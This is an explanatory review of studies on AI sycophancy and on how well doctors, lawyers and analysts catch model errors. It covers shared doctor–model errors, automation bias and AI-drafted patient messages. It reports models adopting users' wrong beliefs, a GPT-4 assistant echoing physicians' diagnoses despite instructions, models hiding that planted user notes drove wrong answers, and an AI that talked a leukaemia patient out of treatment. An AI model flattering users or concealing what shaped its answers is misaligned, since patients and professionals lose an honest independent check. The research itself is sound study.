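The low rates are hard to reconcile with Joy and Farhan's. GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, gave way in 0.4% of Ping and colleagues' follow-up challenges, yet 34.9% of its replies in Joy and Farhan's five-turn dialogues were unsafe. Ping and colleagues asked factual questions and challenged each answer once. Joy and Farhan asked what a person should do, kept pushing, and counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the user's idea at all, even with warnings. Ping and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, including of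 its own answers, although its verdicts overall agreed well with those of two human raters.

### Law and finance

Law has fewer tests, and they measure sycophancy less directly. The closest to a test of a mistaken lawyer is *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which examined AI tools for legal research. Some of its queries rested on a false premise, which GPT-4 and the commercial research tool Lexis+ AI often corrected. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI explained that only intentional interference can, and cited case law. That is a good result for systems that are now old, but the user in these queries asks once and does not argue.

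*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Models' accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% on a set of legal questions and from 65.2% to 50.5% on medical ones as the amount of misleading but authoritative-looking material grew. Larger models tended to resist such material less well than smaller ones. Trusting a false document is different from flattering a user, but the two overlap when a lawyer pastes in a precedent she has misunderstood.

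Clients can mislead a model without arguing with it. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 461 Chinese and US court cases so that a simulated client told the story as the losing or winning party saw it, and used the court's findings as the answer key. Each of 26 models interviewed the client and wrote a legal memo. GPT-5.5, the best of them, scored 0.84 out of 1 for collecting the facts but 0.58 for handling them as the court record required. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for collecting the facts but 0.10 for handling them. It built its memo on the client's theory of underpaid wages without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

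Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy, but they infer it from the gap between the scores and from individual cases. They did not run the same case with a client who had no theory, so some of the gap may be due to weak legal reasoning. Clients who challenged the model harmed its work less than those who deferred to it or said little, so a test using only pushback would miss this problem.

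*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about companies' financial filings. The researchers work for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. In one of their two tests, the user rejected the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. GPT-5.2 kept its 87% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 45%. Most of the models lost much less than that.

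The models did even worse when they were given invented notes about the user's beliefs and past behaviour that pointed towards a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 49% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. About three quarters of GPT-5.2's wrong answers did not mention that the notes had played a part, so an adviser reading one would not know where the error came from. When another model removed the notes beforehand, accuracy recovered to 67% for GPT-5.2 and 61% for Gemini. Zhao and colleagues designed the notes to mislead, and looking up a figure in a filing is very different from advising someone on a pension. But many assistants now store facts about their users, and an adviser's stored preference for a certain fund could skew answers in the same way.

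### From simulated pressure to practice

In most of these experiments, the user is simulated by software or a script and is wrong by design. This helps researchers identify causes, because if the case stays the same and only the user's opinion changes, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the opinion. Simulated users also let researchers try thousands of conversations that would be unethical with real patients.

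It does not show how often models mislead professionals at work, which depends on how often professionals voice a wrong opinion and how hard they press it. Suppose the hospital doctor's first suspicion is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and the model adopts it in 15% of those, close to Luna's rate for near misses. The model would then endorse her mistake in 15 of every 1,000 cases, all of them among the 100 in which she needed correcting.

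A model that ignored doctors' objections would also do well on Resistance but be worse at its job. The simulated patients add no new findings, so a model with the right answer should keep it. But a real doctor has listened to the man's chest and may have a good reason to disagree.

Real patients can be less insistent than the simulated ones, and many would accept the first refusal of a scan, but they can also be far more committed. Manoranjan and colleagues describe the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, whose AI convinced him in 2025 that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. His son got the opinions of two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused the treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer. One case can't show how often this happens, but the stakes were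 far higher than in any ten-turn simulation.

These tests mostly measure models without the safeguards of a finished product or a professional who reads the answer before anyone acts on it. Peng and colleagues left out the supervising doctor to see what the models would do unaided. They caution that a doctor might not have stopped the errors, because the persuasion that works on a model can also work on a clinician. Trials with practising clinicians, including one in which a model echoed their diagnoses, have tested this possibility.

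## What is a check worth when the model agrees with the person checking it?

A second opinion helps only if it is right in some of the cases where the first is wrong. On the optimistic assumption that their errors are independent, a doctor and a model that each err in 10% of cases are both wrong in only 1%. If they err on exactly the same patients, both are wrong in 10%. Their individual accuracy is the same either way, so a hospital can't tell from those two figures which situation it is in.

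Sycophancy makes the doctor and the model more likely to share errors, because a model that adopts the doctor's opinion also adopts her mistakes. But even two judges who never communicate can share more errors than chance predicts, for reasons software engineers worked out in the 1980s.

### Programs that failed together

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. The reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had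 to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, while the paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers made the same mistake of allowing for only one of the two angles that would show it. Students at different universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't fully explain them.

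Advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim was fairly modest. It concerned one small program, and they accepted that extra versions might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect this. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. The chance that a randomly chosen version fails is the average of θ(x) over all inputs. The chance that two versions both fail is the average of θ(x) squared, which is always at least as large as the square of the average:

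P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Whenever some inputs are harder than others, the versions fail together more often than that rate, even if the programmers have never met.

The same arithmetic applies to patients. Suppose 90 of every 100 cases are easy and 10 are hard, and two doctors each get 5% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones wrong. Each doctor then errs in 10% of all cases. Both are wrong in 3.25%, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent, even though neither has influenced the other.

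This result assumes that both judges find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that software versions built by different methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the doctor and the model in the example each had 10 hard cases that the other found easy, both would be wrong in only 0.75% of cases. Such a split is conceivable, given how differently doctors and models learn.

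### Do doctors and models struggle with the same cases?

Doctors' and models' mistakes overlap, but far from completely. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, along with more than 40,000 answers from physicians, and gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses.

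The correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. Combining one physician's answer with one model's, weighted by past accuracy, gave better results than either alone, even though most of the models beat the average physician. When both were wrong, they tended to make different errors, and the disagreement is at least a sign that something is wrong.

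This supports the optimistic view, but the physicians' errors were not independent of the models'. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases and in 62% to 70% of the cases that a model missed. For the strongest model, this implies that both missed it in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. The models are also old. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, so the set probably contains fewer routine complaints than doctors see in a clinic.

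A smaller and weaker study covers newer models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested eight physicians and five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on 150 invented primary care consultations in Polish. Several of the researchers work for the company behind one of the five systems. The physicians' first diagnosis was wrong 43% of the time, and every AI system did better. In eight cases all five systems were wrong, and in seven of those eight, so was every physician who had seen the case. Eight cases are very few, and the answer key may be wrong when everyone misses a case. But the result fits Eckhardt and Lee's argument. As models improve, their remaining errors may increasingly fall on cases that doctors also get wrong.

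Human colleagues also share errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer diagnosis experiment in which groups of people working without AI reached 70.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with the 75.6% expected if their errors had been independent. AI help during the task made participants' remaining mistakes more varied, so using AI does not necessarily lead people to make the same mistakes. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with physicians, particularly when they were wrong, so a second chatbot is probably a worse check on the first than a doctor is.

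No model in these comparisons saw a doctor's answer before giving its own. Zöller and colleagues collected the answers separately and combined them with a formula. Their results therefore describe the errors doctors and models make when sycophancy cannot affect the models' answers.

### An audit of shared errors

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that every hospital measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and a model's errors on its own cases before adopting the model. A clinician records a diagnosis without help, the model receives the same information, and reviewers score both against a reference answer. In each case, both are right, only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong.

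The paper illustrates this with invented numbers. In 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). The example's 1.5% is 2.1 times that, so this hospital could not assume the errors are independent.

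Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. That looks too strict as a general rule. In Zöller and colleagues' data, the ratio was roughly 1.3 to 1.4, yet the physician and model combined did better than either alone. It is also hard to show that a pair meets the standard, because shared errors are rare and the hospital has to be statistically confident that the true rate is below the limit. With 1,000 cases and the example's error rates, we would expect about seven shared errors if the errors were independent, but the hospital would have to find no more than two. A pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of such audits, and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases.

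The audit also hides the clinician's diagnosis from the model, so this stage cannot detect sycophancy. Amoei and colleagues recognise that independence erodes when "the model conforms to the clinician", and they recommend a repeat audit in which clinicians use the model.

To extend the paper's example, suppose the errors are independent except that the model copies the clinician's diagnosis in 30% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. In those cases the model is wrong whenever the clinician is, so shared error rises from 0.71% to about 3.3% (0.3 × 9.5% + 0.7 × 0.71%). This calculation is not in the paper.

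| | Independent errors | Amoei and colleagues' invented audit | Independent errors plus 30% copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Model wrong | 7.5% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Both wrong | 0.71% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Clinician's errors on which the model is right | 92.5% | 84% | 65% |

Copying more than quadruples shared errors but raises the model's own error rate only from 7.5% to 8.1%, which an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss. The rise is small because the clinician is usually right, so the model mostly copies correct diagnoses. The harm is almost entirely in the cases where she needed a second opinion.

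Copying also makes agreement less reassuring. If the doctor and the model always give the same wrong diagnosis when both are wrong, about 0.8% of the diagnoses they agree on are mistaken without copying, and about 3.8% with it. A hospital that sent only disagreements to another doctor would miss all of these mistakes.

The assumed 30% is close to the average rate at which the models tested by Manoranjan and colleagues adopted a patient's plausible mistake. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was about half as high, which would put shared error at about 2.1%. But the simulated patients kept pressing their belief, so a doctor who mentions a suspicion once may have less effect.

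### A model that has seen the doctor's diagnosis

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) recruited 70 US physicians for the trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Nearly all were in internal medicine, and just over half were still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

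The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see its analysis before writing their own, and 43 to write their answers first using ordinary resources such as medical databases. The second group then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case and could revise them afterwards. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and differed, and critique each diagnosis.

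Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's final result. The three-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

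The AI helped whether physicians used it before or after giving their own answers. Among those who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group reviewed the cases a second time without AI, so some of that improvement may have come from the second look alone.

The evidence of echoing came from an unplanned analysis. The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the facilitator noticed during the sessions that it seemed not to. Everett and colleagues then sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and checked whether all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list of five. All three appeared in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not. The suggested next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI had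 seen the physician's answers, and in 24% when it had not.

As counts, that is about 14 of 29 versus one of 29. The gap is too large for chance to explain, and because the researchers matched the two samples by case, easier cases can't explain it either. But the sample covers only two of the six cases, and another model, GPT-4o, determined which diagnoses counted as the same.

The overlap also doesn't prove that the AI copied errors. The physician's three diagnoses may all have been sensible, and a good colleague who heard them might well have kept them on the list. The AI's list had room for two more diagnoses, and the physicians' scores did rise after they read its answer. The trial shows that a doctor's opinion can shape a supposedly independent analysis, and that telling the AI to disregard the opinion doesn't reliably prevent this. It doesn't show how often the AI endorsed a doctor's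 wrong diagnosis.

### Who should answer first?

These results leave hospitals with an awkward choice. If the doctor answers first and shares her opinion, the model may echo it. If the model answers first, the doctor may anchor on its answer, meaning she gives too much weight to the first opinion she sees. Anchoring can lead to errors, and Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by at least 14 percentage points.

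Asking doctors to record their own view before seeing the AI's can reduce anchoring, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own view first agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its view along with the X-ray, whether the AI was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, some of this disagreement meant ignoring good advice. Anchoring was minimal for life-threatening findings, which suggests that the radiologists looked harder when more was at stake.

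A later study, *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern. Eleven doctors diagnosed 82 difficult hormone disorder cases with help from PULSE, a medical model that searches the research literature. Five specialists made their own diagnosis before seeing PULSE's, while three other specialists and three doctors in training saw its answer from the start. The doctors who answered first ended up closer to PULSE. The correlation between whether they were right and whether PULSE was right was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the others.

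PULSE was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. The paper's figures imply that each of the five doctors who had answered first finished with the right diagnosis in at most three of those 35. The doctors who used PULSE from the start got between three and 14 of them right. Overall accuracy was still similar in the two groups, because the doctors who followed PULSE less closely also missed more of the cases it got right.

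The groups were tiny and contained different doctors, so the order may not explain the difference between them. The tasks also differed from those of the veterinary study. Radiologists judge X-rays every day and may see little reason to defer to the AI. Specialists with a few years' experience diagnosed on average only about 35% of these rare diseases correctly without help, so they had good reason to defer to a system that got 57% right. Having the doctor answer first evidently does not guarantee that she keeps her own judgement once she sees the AI's answer.

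It also doesn't stop the model from echoing the doctor unless someone keeps her answer from the model. Everett and colleagues tried to do this with an instruction. Withholding the text would be safer, so that each side answers before seeing the other's answer, but when a doctor asks a chatbot about her own patient, her question will often reveal what she suspects.

A doctor who anchors on a model's wrong answer may make an error she would not have made alone. If the model instead echoes her own mistake, she is worse off only if she takes the agreement as confirmation, and some evidence suggests she would. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with the help of an image classifier. The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve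 the radiologists' accuracy on average. Two mistakes together best explained the data. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

That classifier had no access to the radiologists' opinions. When a doctor tells a chatbot what she suspects, it may be repeating her view, and its agreement then deserves even less weight as separate evidence. If she says she suspects pneumonia and decides against a scan after the chatbot agrees, she may have counted her own opinion twice.

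## Do clinicians notice when a chatbot is wrong?

In experiments, doctors have corrected anywhere from about a third of an AI's errors to most of them. The calculation behind the optimistic reply used a catch rate of 90%, but few studies have found a rate close to that. The rate depends partly on the kind of error. A doctor will more easily spot a dangerous dose for a patient she has just examined than a missing warning in a polite message.

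Researchers usually measure how often doctors catch an AI's errors by planting errors in its advice and counting how many remain after the doctor's review. This way they know where every error is, which nobody knows in an ordinary clinic.

### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice a chatbot's errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the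 six cases. According to the trial's description on Veeva, a clinical trials database, these errors were subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, citing the findings for and against each, and choosing a final diagnosis and sensible next steps. Those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% of cases without it, and the gap after adjustment was 18.3 points.

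These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations because they include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in about 54% to 62% of the altered cases, depending on whether the adjusted or raw gap between the groups is used. That range probably still overstates how often physicians catch wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right answers must have come from physicians who never saw the wrong advice.

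GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here than in most studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same team, tests warning cues in a similar set-up with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians.

### Would a mistaken colleague do the same damage?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information ordinarily makes doctors perform worse, whatever its source. On this view, Qazi and colleagues showed that bad advice worsens diagnosis, and calling the effect "automation bias" adds a claim about machines that they did not test.

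The objection is fair. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), lists only two groups, both with AI. Two more groups would have helped.

The first is a group of doctors who get no advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors get 90% of the altered cases right with good advice and 60% with bad advice. If they would get 85% right without advice, the bad advice lowered their score by 25 points. If they would get only 65% right, it lowered their score by five points, and the other 25 points of the gap come from good advice helping the comparison group. The trial can't show which of these is true.

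A second comparison group would get the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under a human colleague's name. Its results would settle the disagreement between Qazi and colleagues and their critics. If scores fall as much under the colleague's name as under ChatGPT's, the critics are right. If they fall less, the extra drop with ChatGPT is automation bias in the strict sense.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine accurate or inaccurate advice about chest X-rays, and told them it came from either an AI or a human expert. The radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other specialists 38% better. The supposed source made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought an AI had written it, but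 the advice apparently influenced them anyway.

That favours the critics, but a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), suggests that the label can matter, at least when the advice is good. All the advice in that study was correct, and physicians were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI. Findings about short comments on an X-ray also don't settle the question for a chatbot that argues in fluent paragraphs.

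The dispute changes little about the catch rate, because a doctor who sends a patient home on bad advice has missed the error, whoever gave the advice. It matters more for deciding what to compare the chatbot with. If colleagues mislead doctors just as easily, a chatbot that errs less often than a colleague could leave patients better off even if doctors catch few of its errors. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* also points out that nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another, but designers can change how an AI presents its advice.

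### Errors the doctor would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes a comparison group without AI advice, which Qazi and colleagues lacked, and uses the AI's own errors instead of planted ones. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and produced a running list of likely diagnoses. The doctor could see the list in a random selection of consultations, and the software kept it hidden in the rest.

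By hiding the AI's list, the researchers could count how often doctors make the AI's mistake without having seen it. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time with the list hidden and 55.8% with the list visible. So roughly 70% of the matching errors in the visible group would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference is consistent with some doctors adopting the AI's mistake, but with so few doctors it could be chance (P = 0.09).

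The 38.8% figure is large in itself. The cases were deliberately hard, and the AI had only the answers to questions the doctor chose to ask. If a doctor never asks about a long flight, for example, neither she nor the assistant has that clue.

Overall, the assistant helped the doctors, whose three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The gain for the first diagnosis alone was inconclusive. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors in the comparison group could not consult reference works, which they could do in a real clinic. Still, the study suggests that doctors can miss many of an AI's errors and do better with it than alone.

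Doctors also pass over good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. Those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. So doctors have difficulty telling a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, which is a broader problem than believing whatever it tells them.

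### When doctors hold firm

The most encouraging evidence comes from a simulated ward, where Komorowski and colleagues gave 38 intensive care doctors AI treatment recommendations, some of them unsafe. Most of the doctors promptly rejected the unsafe ones, and many asked a senior colleague for help.

The set-up made errors easier to catch than they would be when diagnosing from a page. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the published version of the study, each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. For each one, the doctor reviewed the data, examined a mannequin, and prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for the next hour. The cases were typical of what these doctors treat. In a pilot with other doctors, agreement about which recommendations were safe was 93%, so the unsafe ones were fairly plain to a specialist. The doctors in the study caught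 a high share of them, as one would hope.

The doctors in the skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues also seemed resilient, but their unaided accuracy was too low to fall far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment on doctors who started with much higher accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

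| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. This study also had no comparison group that worked without suggestions. The radiologists would have rated some of these mammograms wrongly without the AI, so it did not cause every error.

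Neither the intensive care doctors nor the radiologists were dealing with a chatbot. The review raises the concern that a chatbot's assured prose could make matters worse, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. Xu and colleagues' experiment partly answers the question for doctors. Zewe reports that the clinicians did best when given a verdict with no explanation, and that explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy less than any other kind.

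### Drafted replies to patients

Approving a drafted message is routine, unlike diagnosis, which doctors know is hard. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports that more than 100 US health systems already use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes.

Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area to each review 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts were wrong. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

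For each of the four wrong drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the error adequately, according to Epocrates' summary of the results. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the wrong drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four, so the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. Only five noticed the problem with the child's message.

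For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without changing a word, while 13 to 15 missed the error. So at least four physicians, and perhaps as many as eight, edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would overlook these cases.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Only one of the 20 physicians had sent no faulty replies, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent an error to a simulated patient. Their opinion is understandable, because physicians who miss an error have seen nothing to make them think the drafts are unsafe. A hospital can therefore learn very little from physicians' confidence about what share of errors they catch.

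The study was small and had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some physicians might have missed the child's ketoacidosis even without a draft, particularly during a long session at a screen. Misspelling a drug's name is also much less serious than overlooking a clot, though the physicians missed each of the four errors about equally often. Still, the result counts against the premise that physicians will catch the errors in drafts they review. Every draft went to a licensed physician for review, but the physicians caught only about a third of the errors.

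### When the outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians in total, that tested whether doctors who miss an AI's errors at first learn to notice them when patients fail to respond as the AI predicted.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. The labels were worthless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference the drug made to the recovery rate.

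| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

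The physicians followed the AI's labels in both experiments, and seeing 60 patients did not change their minds. Their mistake in the first experiment is somewhat excusable, because they gave the useful drug to more of the patients labeled "highly sensitive", so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of them would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, and the labels would have looked correct to a physician who kept a rough tally. To notice the error, the physician had to compare only the patients who had taken the drug, about 70% of whom recovered under either label.

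The second experiment rules out that explanation. Patients recovered at the same rate regardless of their label or what the physician did, yet the physicians rated the drug 20 points higher for patients the AI had expected to benefit. Only that difference is due to the label. The physicians also rated the useless drug at 47 for patients the AI had expected not to benefit, a mistake people commonly make when most patients recover anyway.

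Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians in the first experiment about their attitudes to AI. Neither their general opinion of AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. This result and the suspicious radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study suggest that telling doctors to be sceptical of AI may have little effect.

The task was very different from medical practice. The physicians were recruited through an online survey platform and reported their own profession. They saw only the label and the outcomes, with no medical history or test results, and were not told whether the system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification is often sensible, since doctors learn to work within established systems unless they have a strong reason not to. The physicians also had no conversation with the AI, which appeared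 only as the source of a label. In 2025, the team had found the same pattern among internet users with labels that it had not attributed to an AI, which further supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

### Drafts in real inboxes

Live use differs from the simulation of drafted messages mainly because clinicians ignore most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 studies, including several pilots in working clinics. In one pilot, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, the average rate was 20% among 162 clinicians. In a third, it was 17.5% at first and 35.8% later, after nurses had joined the physicians. Clinicians in that third pilot used only 2.6% of the drafts with minimal or no edits. If that is a share of all drafts, about 7% to 15% of the drafts they used went out more or less as written.

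A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found low adoption in the pilots, a near-universal need for edits, and inconsistent time savings. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply at NYU, though reviewing and editing may cancel this out. In one pilot in the scoping review, clinicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. They complained of an "overly nice tone" and in some replies kept the pleasantries while rewriting the substance. This is mildly reassuring about safety, because these clinicians were evidently reading the drafts.

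Discarding a draft keeps its errors from the patient. In a simulation that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to cancer patients risked severe harm or death. Suppose that 7% of a clinic's drafts are that dangerous, that clinicians use 20% of drafts regardless of quality, and that they miss two thirds of the errors in those they use, as physicians did in Biro and colleagues' study. Out of 10,000 drafts, 700 would be dangerous, clinicians would use 140 of these, and about 93 would reach patients uncorrected. If clinicians used every draft, about 467 would. These figures come from different sources, and the true numbers could be much lower, since clinicians surely discard bad drafts more often than good ones.

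Most of the protection in this example comes from clinicians not using the tool, and that protection will not last if the drafts improve. The pilots mostly tested GPT-4. With a better model, clinicians would probably use more drafts and might read them less closely. But fewer of the drafts would be wrong, so the total harm could rise or fall.

The pilots also don't show what share of errors clinicians caught. They mainly measured how often clinicians used drafts, how heavily they edited them, how long they took and whether they liked the tool. An edited message may still contain the mistake, as Biro and colleagues' results show, so someone would have to check the sent messages against the patients' records to know how many errors got through. The simulation did count missed errors exactly, but it included only 20 physicians, who knew that no patient would read the reply.

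A randomised trial in real clinics provides slightly more direct evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by specialists who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes written by specialists who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the specialists' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans showed no significant differences. Wholesale copying would probably have shown up in these comparisons, but accepting one wrong suggestion in fifty would not have, so the result is better evidence against lazy copying than for a high rate of catching errors.

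### Errors that agree with the doctor

Every doctor in the trial sees the same planted error, whatever she already suspects. Suppose researchers alter the case of the man with a clot in his lung so that the chatbot recommends treatment for pneumonia. The advice gives a doctor who suspects a clot a reason to look again, because it conflicts with her view, but it matches the view of a doctor who suspects pneumonia. The trial's average combines both kinds of doctor, and Qazi and colleagues cannot separate them without knowing what each doctor thought before reading the advice.

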